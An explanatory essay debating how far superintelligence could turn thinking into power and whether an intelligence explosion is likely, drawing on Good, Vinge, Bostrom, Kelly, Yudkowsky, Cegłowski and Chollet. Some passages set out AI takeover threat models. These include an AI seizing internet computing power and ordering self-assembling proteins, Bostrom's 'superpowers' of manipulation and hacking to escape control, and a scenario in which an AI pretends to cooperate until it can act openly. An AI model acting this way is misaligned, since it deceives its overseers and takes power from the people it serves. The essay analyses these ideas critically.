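# Limits on superintelligence: what intelligence alone can achieve, and whether networked computers could produce a singularity

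## What the dispute is about

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers disagree about how much such a system could do. Some think it could do anything physics allows, because an intelligent enough mind would find a way around every other obstacle. Others think that hardware, signal delays, and the pace of experiments and construction would limit it much as they limit people. Writers also disagree about how a superintelligence could arise, and in particular whether many connected computers could set off runaway growth in AI ability.

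Suppose a mind thinks a thousand times faster than a person and has one data centre, an internet connection and a week. How much could it achieve? In that week, it could do about nineteen years' worth of human thinking.

One answer is that intelligence alone is almost enough to achieve mastery over matter. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes a scenario of this kind from advocates. A smarter-than-human AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. A few hours later it has solved the folding problem for artificial proteins, so it can predict the shape a designed protein will take. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins). Two days later a courier delivers a set of proteins which, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device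 that can build more advanced devices. Kelly himself expects "not much" to happen the day after such a mind appears, because experiments take time however fast anyone thinks.

These answers differ over the courier's two days, which give a mind running at a thousand times human speed about five and a half years of thought. Someone who expects the scenario to work will see that as time to get the next step right. A sceptic will point out that the week has room for nineteen years of thought but only three deliveries. Both can accept every number in the story, but they disagree about how many deliveries the job needs.

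### Two meanings of "genie"

The first answer treats a superintelligence like a genie that can achieve almost anything by thinking. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner, who could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "genie" a narrower meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, his genie is an AI that carries out one high-level command and then waits for another. He distinguished it from the oracle, which only answers questions, the sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-range objectives, and the tool. He classified these AIs by how people might keep control of them, and thought that all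 four types could ultimately do the same things because each could more or less emulate the others. Even a program with limited power works like a genie in this sense if it books one flight and then waits for its next instruction.

Bostrom has also used the genie image more loosely. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes him as saying that nobody can expect to keep a super-intelligent genie in its bottle for long. The dispute over limits concerns only the genie as an image of unlimited power.

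### How able is superintelligent?

Human-level AI, which many writers call AGI (artificial general intelligence), is a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at the median person in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They expect the first system that reaches it to be superhuman at a good share of these tasks, because current models already outperform people at many things.

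They set a much higher standard for superintelligence. The system has to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do or care about, which rules out programs that excel in a single domain, such as the Go player AlphaGo. As an illustration, they describe tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The technology is fixed at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, and without a cut-off the experts could in principle build a superintelligence first and give it the problem.

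Other writers set different thresholds. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he again defines it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. That is a lower threshold than DeepMind's, so readers comparing forecasts of "superintelligence" need to check which definition each forecaster is using.

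Thinking faster is different from thinking better. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that it captured what a better kind of mind would be like. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed might live through a thousand years without having one human insight. The mind with a week and a data centre is superhuman only in his weak sense, unless it also thinks better than people do.

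All these definitions concern how well a system thinks, not what it could bring about. Genewein and colleagues state that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation both set limits on it. They do not consider it certain that one could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with tiny robots. Accepting even the strictest definition therefore leaves the question about the week open.

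### Good's argument, and the word "singularity"

An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives the usual picture, in which years of advances happen within months. The speed of the explosion depends on the generation time, which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes.

The argument for expecting an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

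Chalmers spells out the step that Good took quickly. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. If each machine uses this ability, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

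Good's argument is valid, but it proves less than people often take from it. It assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between systems, which Chalmers points out and then questions. It also assumes that nothing stops the machines from using their abilities, though Chalmers lists disaster, disinclination and active prevention as things that might. Even if every machine improves on the last, progress could be slow or limited, because each round might take longer than the one before or bring a smaller gain. Working out how fast and how far the machines would improve requires a different kind of evidence.

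In its loose sense, "singularity" means the outcome of an intelligence explosion, whatever the shape of the growth. In its strict sense, it means a growth curve that would reach infinity at a finite date. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, published a month before that date, recalls the episode. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), thinks the laws of physics will likely prevent a strict singularity in computing. He adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that growth stopping there would still transform the world. The dispute is therefore about the loose sense.

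Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century. Vinge, who brought the word "singularity" into wide use, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He named large computer networks that "wake up" as one possible route to it. In a 2008 essay, Kelly gave an early and blunt version of the reply that thinking is only part of the work.

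### Machines and the distances between them

Part of the argument about limits concerns latency, the delay between sending a signal and its arrival. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message from London to New York takes at least 28 thousandths of a second, and the reply takes at least as long. People barely notice this delay, but to a mind a thousand times faster, the whole exchange would seem to take nearly a minute.

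Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second. A home line of 100 megabits a second can download a five-gigabyte film in just under seven minutes. More bandwidth does not mean less latency, which is the delay before data arrives. A van full of hard disks carries a huge amount of data per second, but the first byte arrives hours after the van sets off.

A cluster is a group of computers in one place, linked fast enough to work as one machine. A signal crosses a 100-metre hall in about half a millionth of a second, and crossing the Atlantic takes it about 56,000 times as long. This difference in delay is the main physical difference between a data centre and a worldwide network with the same number of computers.

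Engineers count AI computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 3.7 times 1.2. Hutter cites estimates that put the human brain's capacity at between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. A person doing one operation every second would need more than thirty million years to do 10<sup>15</sup> of them. The estimates rest on indirect methods, such as counting neurons and synapses. They describe only raw capacity, so a machine that reached the same figure would not necessarily match the mind.

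Distributed computing means dividing one computation among several machines that must exchange messages. Similarly, ten teachers who divide a thousand exam scripts, at six minutes a script, can finish in ten hours instead of the hundred that one teacher would need. If all ten must also confer for one minute about every script to keep their marking consistent, that adds almost seventeen hours, more than the marking itself takes. The added time is coordination overhead, the work and delay spent on keeping the parts of a system consistent. Computations vary from those that need hardly any coordination to those that need it at every step, so how much a particular AI system gains from more machines depends on the kind of computation it runs.

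### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue about superintelligence often conflate three claims. The first is that intelligence can be turned into power with little else needed. The second is that adding machines adds intelligence. The third is Good's claim that gains in intelligence produce further gains without an early stop, which people usually state more strongly than he could prove.

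In the week with the courier, the claim in dispute is the one about power. Assessing it requires knowing how much of a task is thinking and how much is waiting, measuring and building. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and asks how much more gets done if intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. The gain might well be large in mathematics and small in a trial of an anti-ageing drug.

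In the claim about machines, "more" can mean several things. A thousand copies of one system can answer a thousand questions at once, but it is less obvious that together they can answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Vinge's example of the dog is a reason not to assume they can. On the other side, Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. They treat large collectives of AI systems and self-improvement as separate possible routes to superintelligence.

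The dispute over the feedback claim is about when growth would stop, since hardly anyone argues that it would continue forever. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in any finite system to slow growth well before infinity and bend the curve into an S, but they regard the point at which this happens for AI research as unknown. The question is no longer confined to philosophy. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further and referred to an intelligence explosion in 2027 in the title of its November 2026 update, which is cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

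A person can accept one of these claims and reject another, as several of the writers already named do. Kelly accepts much of the claim about machines, since he expects a smarter-than-human mind to emerge from the internet's computers, quite possibly before 2045. But he denies that this mind could then cure death by thought alone. Amodei finds it implausible that the world would be transformed within seconds or days, and equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. In a footnote to the same essay, he says that powerful AI will probably help make still more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish.

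The opposite combination is just as coherent. Human engineers might take thirty years to build a system that out-thinks any organisation, without an intelligence explosion. That system might still need only a week and an internet connection to achieve its goals.

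## The case that intelligence is enough

Writers who think that a week and an internet connection could be enough begin by comparing people with other animals. People are weaker than gorillas and slower than leopards, yet they largely decide whether either species survives. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge, Bostrom (2009) credits this dominance to the ingenuity of human brains. Because every invention and theory had to pass through a human mind, he thinks brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. In his later book of the same name, Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and warns that the fate of people could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

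The full argument needs three more premises: human brains are far from the best possible, a better mind could find routes to its goals that people cannot foresee, and it could get tools, money and helpers by thinking.

### What the comparison with animals supports

If intelligence generally brought power, other animals should show the same pattern. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says its author, who claims no expertise, knows of no such pattern. Lions and leopards quite often kill chimpanzees, and the cleverest species in an area does not usually control it. *Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading group's summaries, quotes a similar objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Davis argues that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the step that set humans apart, but the earlier growth brought no comparable gain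 in power. He asks whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

Advocates can reply that power arrived at a threshold, when brains became good enough for knowledge to build up over generations. The same summary raises the possibility that the decisive change was in how well people stored and passed on knowledge, not in general intelligence. This would weaken the case for a lone genius, but not obviously the case for AI, since a program can read most of what people have written and pass on what it learns by copying itself. Either way, the human example is a single event that took tens of thousands of years, so it cannot show how much power the next increase in intelligence would bring, or how soon.

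### Room above the human brain

On an evolutionary timescale, people built civilisations almost as soon as the cleverest of them could. The forum post *Why do people think humans are stupid* therefore puts humans close to the minimum intelligence needed to build one. It compares them to the first amphibian that crawled onto a beach with primitive lungs, long before animals became good at living on land.

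Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, write that evolution leaves so much room for improvement because it is slow. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a mutation that raises reproductive success by 3%, which is a lot. Such a mutation takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, which would be about 19,000 years for people.

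Evolution also works by small changes to existing designs, and each change has to be useful straight away. If an improvement needs five gene variants at once, and one animal in ten has each of them, only one animal in 100,000 will have all five. This is why evolution has not rerouted a nerve to the giraffe's throat, as an engineer could. The nerve still runs down the neck, around the main artery from the heart and back up again, a route that was direct in fish.

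A designer who can plan ahead escapes these restrictions. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that physics permits minds that never sleep, copy themselves, trade experiences and think tens of thousands of times faster than people.

A better mind does not guarantee better results at every task, however. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses "ample headroom" to describe the common assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people in virtually all domains. Some tasks have no headroom. For example, a superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. The amount of headroom has to be worked out separately for each task.

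### Routes that nobody foresees

An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes a common exchange. Sceptics object that some of the feats people imagine for superintelligence might be physically impossible. Advocates answer that many things look impossible to a mind too weak to see how to do them. For example, a chimpanzee at the top of a tree might feel safe from people because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

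The chimpanzee wrongly concludes that no route exists because it cannot imagine one. Sceptics who list the obstacles to a takeover can make the same mistake. But the example does not show that a route exists to any particular goal, since some things that look impossible really are. The chimpanzee's list also mixes things that need very different resources. One person in a forest could make a ladder in an afternoon, but making a helicopter requires mines, factories and thousands of other people.

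*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* argues from the example of a few people who each have one skill so extreme that others find their feats hard to believe. One commenter adds that a system that had all of these skills, and could use many of them in parallel, would be a completely different matter.

### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky made his best-known argument for the power of reasoning in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Some brighten and some dim, so each change can carry one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Almost all the brainpower on Earth goes into studying the sequence.

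The researchers look for repetition. The bits fall into groups of 32, and neighbouring groups are similar. After 512 groups the message starts to roughly repeat, as each row of dots in a picture resembles the row above. They conclude that they are receiving a grid 512 cells wide. The stars stop after about a month and a half, when the grid has 256 rows and contains about 4.2 million bits.

After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, as a photograph shows a three-dimensional scene on a flat surface. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. To avoid theories that merely fit the data they came from, the researchers show bright students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

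A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the objects in five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. Physicists write equations for the movements. Ten years after that, they have to make a major correction because the third grid is the first to contain information about acceleration. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

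Three pictures are needed because one picture of a falling apple gives its position, two give its average speed and three give its acceleration. An apple dropped from rest has fallen 4.9 centimetres after a tenth of a second, 19.6 after two tenths and 44.1 after three. It falls 14.7 centimetres between the first and second pictures and 24.5 between the second and third. The difference is 9.8 centimetres, which corresponds to the familiar 9.8 metres per second squared.

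Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. The blogger titotal has since investigated this claim.

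His standard for an ideal reasoner is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that covers every hypothesis a computer program could express. It starts by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, then adjusts the weights as each bit arrives. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining weight, so twenty bits could at best pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. The 4.2 million bits of the first grid could therefore convey an enormous amount, although repetition reduces it. The procedure would need infinite computing power, so no real machine could carry it out.

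The story then reverses the roles. The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim, and humanity seems to live in a simulation on one of their computers. People hide their intelligence and talk the senders into giving them internet access. The humans then follow much the same plan as the AI in Kelly's courier scenario, ending with proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines. All this takes three of the senders' days, or half a billion human years.

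These figures make humanity about sixty billion times faster than the senders, so the ten years people spend on each grid are about five thousandths of a second to the senders. A mind a thousand times faster than a person would have only five seconds to think in that time. Yudkowsky can reply that a better reasoner would need much less time than a civilisation of physicists, but the story does not support this, because the people in it succeed through decades of work by a whole planet.

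### Bostrom's three forms and six superpowers

The people in the story have speed, numbers and unusual ability. Bostrom treats these advantages separately in his 2014 book, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and it improves when it gains more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do things that other animals cannot.

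Each form suits different tasks. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom nevertheless thinks any of the three forms could eventually lead to the others, so all three could come to do the same things. For example, a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. But this can hold only above some minimum level of ability, since Vinge's speeded-up dog would never design a human mind, however long it had.

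Bostrom also describes six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* gives their uses:

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Getting support, influencing what people do and escaping their control |
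| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for a takeover |

An AI would not need all six at the start. One that was very good at AI research might use that skill to give itself the social skills it lacked. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that helps more and more with improving itself, until it does most of that work and causes an intelligence explosion. It then makes a long-term plan while pretending to cooperate, and finally acts openly.

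Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. To have a hacking superpower, an AI would have to outdo all other hackers and their tools together, not just be the best hacker in the world. An AI with superpowers would be formidable almost by definition, but it is less clear whether greater intelligence would be enough to give it any.

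Bostrom argues that human intelligence would be enough for a "wise singleton" to take over much of the accessible universe. A wise singleton is an agent with no opponents or internal conflicts that is patient and careful about threats to its existence. His argument is a good reason to think that modest intelligence can achieve a great deal given enough time, but a weaker reason to expect much from the mind in the data centre, which has a week and might have billions of opponents.

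### From thinking to acting

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, according to Lawfare's review of their book. That prediction depends partly on what a superintelligence would want. It also depends on their claim that humanity would lose a conflict with one, which concerns the limits of intelligence and is the subject of the book's sixth chapter, "We'd Lose".

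*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts that the outside world would slow a superintelligence down. It says that minds a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster. It compares this to a three-hour shopping trip in which two hours are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

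But they think intelligence could shorten the remaining hour too. A better reasoner might find the answer in existing data, as when Einstein's theory accounted for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. It might think of a faster test, or run many unreliable tests in parallel. Instead of ordering a series of drugs from a laboratory, it might order one bacterium that could make them all. It might also skip the tests and build a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was right.

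Their historical example, the Human Genome Project, is less impressive than these suggestions. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment, which does show that clever people work on whatever is holding them up. But the project finished only two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million below its $3 billion budget, saving 13% of the time and 10% of the money.

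An AI in a data centre would also need a way to act in the physical world. Advocates expect it to get people to do physical tasks for it, since it could earn money and persuade people over the internet. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even this does not require superintelligence, because a huge and rapidly growing population of AIs, each only about as capable as a skilled person, could come to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources. This version of the argument depends more on the number of AIs than on their intelligence, so it also requires enough computers to run them all.

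### Limits far above the human level

Careful advocates do not claim that a superintelligence could do anything. In a discussion of the forum post *Against intelligence*, one defender agrees that "superintelligence is not literally omnipotence". Yudkowsky accepts in *That Alien Message* that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can learn from a finite amount of data, but he objects to the assumption that this limit must be close to what people are used to. He points out that "the power output of a supernova is 'bounded'" too, yet a fire-resistant suit would not protect anyone from it. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its data efficiently.

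Yudkowsky and Soares similarly concede that early smarter-than-human AIs might not be able to build machines atom by atom, though they think physics allows such machines. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could build them, because they consider the task mostly a matter of thinking. They say their argument does not depend on this, and the takeover scenario in their book does not use such machines.

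They claim that the limits lie far above the human level, and that an AI could defeat humanity without getting near them. To refute this, a sceptic has to find a limit low enough to stop the AI before it has the power it needs. Pointing to the speed of light or the laws of thermodynamics does not do that.

### The premise that carries the most weight

The case depends above all on whether intelligence can be converted into power. Someone could agree that far better minds are possible, and that they would see ways to reach a goal that people miss, but still doubt that such minds could use them from inside a data centre.

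The step from intelligence to power can be easy to miss because "intelligence" has several meanings. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom for using the word in three quite different ways, including the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a quantity on a single scale. More intelligence would bring more power by definition if the word meant success at achieving goals, but the connection needs evidence if it means skill at cognitive tasks.

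Advocates of this view often use chess as an analogy. A person playing a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, but can predict that it will win. The analogy shows that people can lose to a better thinker without foreseeing how. But chess gives both players the same sixteen pieces, a full view of the board and equal turns, so the result depends almost entirely on thinking. If the program has only a king and its opponent has a king and queen, any competent amateur can win, however far ahead the program calculates. An AI running on someone else's computers might start at a similar disadvantage, although, unlike a chess player, it could try to buy more resources or persuade people on the other side to help it.

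Yudkowsky and Soares prefer an analogy with the Spanish conquistadors. Groups of people have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups with similar brains. This is closer to a real struggle for power than chess is. However, the Spaniards who invaded Mexico in 1519 already had ships, steel, horses and cannon, which they owed to an economy across the ocean. Smallpox then killed a large part of the population they were fighting. Since both sides had the same kind of brain, the conquest is evidence for the power of accumulated technology, and only indirectly for that of intelligence. Advocates still have to show that a superintelligence could quickly build a similar lead from whatever it had at the start.

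How Hernán Cortés got his army is the part of his story that best supports the view that intelligence is enough. He landed in Mexico with only a few hundred soldiers and found tens of thousands of allies there, many of whom already had reasons to fight the Aztecs.

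## The case that a superintelligence stays bound by the world

Cortés depended on allies whose quarrel with the Aztecs began before he arrived, and a cleverer commander could not have invented them. Sceptics about the power of superintelligence think that every clever agent depends on its surroundings in this way. Most accept that a machine could think better than people do, but they expect it to also need experimental results, equipment, time and people's cooperation. They doubt that thinking alone could supply these.

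### Kelly on thinking and work

Kelly calls the opposite belief "thinkism". In his 2008 post on The Technium, he says the courier scenario confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the published biology, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take "calendar time", so a fast thinker has to wait as long for the results as a slow one.

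An AI might try to avoid the wait by simulating the cell. In a 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel, Kelly replies that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. An astronomer can calculate a century of Mars's orbit in a moment because the calculation ignores almost everything about Mars but its position, speed and mass. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does. Someone therefore has to choose what to leave out, then check the simplified model against real cells, which still grow at their usual speed.

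Kelly thinks simulations would help researchers pick promising experiments, and he expects AI to speed up discovery significantly. But he rules out instant discovery, in the minute, hour, day or year that a smarter-than-human AI appears. A cure for ageing that took twenty years instead of two hundred would be consistent with his argument about experiments.

In *Think Twice* (2013), the futurist Michael Anissimov responds to the 2008 post. He agrees that science will still need real experiments, but he disputes how many are needed and how long they must take.

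His evidence on the number of experiments is that people often overlook what they could already work out. The Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. Anissimov also cites a study in which half the respondents recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was only six pixels by seven, or about 168 bits of information. The balloon is the better example, because the respondents already knew Napoleon's face and only had to pick it out from the faces they remembered, which is a different task from learning something that nobody knows.

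To save time, Anissimov suggests running experiments faster, on a smaller scale and in parallel, and choosing them better. He describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. If each test took a week, one researcher doing them in turn would need almost thirty years, while the machine would finish in a week. But ten tests that each depend on the result of the one before would take ten weeks, however many machines the laboratory owned. Parallel testing therefore answers Kelly's objection only when researchers can list all the candidates in advance. When each result determines what to try next, a better mind might still save time by needing fewer rounds. Anissimov raises the possibility that a higher intelligence could learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand.

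### Is intelligence one quantity?

Kelly's 2017 essay also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, like loudness. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, which no scientific measurement would let them do. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at most other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He expects many kinds of artificial mind, each better than people at some tasks. He compares them to the machines of the industrial revolution, which together outperform the human body, though no single machine beats an average person at everything a body can do.

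The comparison with people does not require a single scale. If a system does better than people at every task on a list, it is ahead however the tasks are weighted. Genewein and colleagues also refer to the Legg-Hutter score, a single number that gives an agent's average performance over every task a computer could in principle set, with more weight for simpler tasks. Nobody can calculate it exactly, but it gives a definite meaning to the idea that one agent is more generally intelligent than another.

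Kelly has a stronger argument when he says that designers have to trade some abilities for others. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised program may beat even the theoretically best general agent on a particular set of tests. But a superintelligence could use specialised programs, as people use calculators, so it would not have to beat them all.

Kelly also argues that intelligence is probably finite, because temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to be, and he asks why people could not already be at the maximum. They could be, but the existence of a maximum is no evidence that people have reached it. Speed is finite, for example, but its limit, the speed of light, is about ten million times the speed of a cheetah. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau near the human level unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, because computers can gain speed, memory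 and extra copies in ways that brains cannot.

Kelly also wrote in 2017 that he could find evidence of exponential growth in the resources that went into AI, but not in its performance. That observation is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 international review that found progress on many AI tests was accelerating, though this does not show how long the acceleration will last.

### Cegłowski's six premises

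The programmer Maciej Cegłowski reconstructed Bostrom's argument before attacking it. In his 2016 talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, he lists six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, so electronics could in principle reproduce what it does.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
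4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and could redesign itself without having to relearn everything at a human pace.
6. Whatever its goals were, an AI would want to improve itself, and could do so again and again.

He largely accepts the premises about existing minds, the brain and computer hardware. He even defends the premise about possible minds with an analogy. A motorcycle can go faster than a cheetah, but evolution had no direct path to one, and a person who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. He says nobody knows whether the cleverest possible mind would be twice as clever as people or sixty thousand times as clever. His reservation is that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to show that it can keep increasing. Human-level intelligence might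 be a compromise, because a much more intelligent mind would have some crippling disadvantage.

Cegłowski disputes the premise about speed. He points out that intelligent creatures start out helpless and spend years learning from the people around them, and argues that an AI would also have to learn from people, at the speed at which people talk and act. This objection is now much weaker. Current language models can take in several books in seconds. And because an AI's memories can be copied along with its program, as Genewein and colleagues note, only the first copy would need to spend years learning from people.

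He disputes the premise about self-improvement with the example of a surgeon, who cannot find the part of his own brain that is good at surgery and operate on it to become a better surgeon. An AI's abilities may be just as hard to separate. It might also not try to improve itself, like the brilliant room-mate who spent his days playing World of Warcraft. The philosopher David Thorstad has since questioned runaway self-improvement in much more detail.

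Power appears in none of the six premises, only in the conclusion, where the AI persuades people to give it factories, custom-made DNA or an internet connection. Cegłowski attacks this step with his most memorable examples. He says Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, however much he knew about cats. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill emus that were damaging farms, but the emus scattered and survived.

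Advocates can reply that most cats eventually get to the vet, and that Australian farmers had more success with fences and bounties than the soldiers did with guns. An intelligent agent that fails with one method can look for another. But getting a cat to the vet takes hands, and fencing a farm takes wire and labour. An AI on a server would start with none of these, so it would have to persuade or pay someone who had them.

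The second half of the talk compares belief in superintelligence to a religion. The comparison might be a reason to examine the arguments more carefully, but it isn't evidence about where the limits are.

### Chollet on surroundings

Cegłowski also remarks that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip. François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used program for building neural networks, focused on this dependence on surroundings in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In a summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He holds that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation rather than in brains, and that the environment currently holds people back.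 If he is right, a better brain in the same surroundings might achieve little more than the old one.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts part of this in a blog post about the essay. He agrees that the people who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone, and mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little of note as an adult. But he argues that science can speed up, because a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would make discoveries sooner. He adds that science already accelerates itself, since quantum physics helps engineers build computers, which help physicists do physics. His reply works even if Chollet is right that intelligence belongs mainly to civilisations, because AI systems could enlarge the civilisation.

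Much of Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concerns Chollet's claim that general intelligence does not exist. Chollet based this claim on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems.

Coin flips show why the theorem is true. If all eight possible sequences of three flips are equally likely, two heads in a row are followed by a third head exactly half the time, and no method of predicting the next flip can be right more often than that on average. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it matters, because the real world has patterns that a mind can learn and is not a random choice from all possible worlds.

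His example is Laplace's rule of succession, which applies to a coin that may be biased by an unknown amount. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip this probability of landing heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of one half. After four heads and no tails it gives five sixths, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two thirds. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule will get close to 73% within a couple of hundred flips, and it would learn a 7% chance of heads just as well. A predictor that always answered 73% would do slightly better than the rule on the 73% coin and very badly on the 7% coin. People are more general still. If a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a person soon predicts every flip, while Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads.

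Generality therefore comes in degrees, and a mind can be very general without being able to solve every possible problem. People evolved on Earth but could still work on the Moon, because the same physics applies there. This answers Chollet's use of the theorem, but not his claim that surroundings are the bottleneck.

MIRI's reply to that claim uses Go to show that a program can sometimes do without the culture that people need. Human masters learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger opponents, so much of their skill comes from their culture. AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games, far surpassed them after playing against itself for three days.

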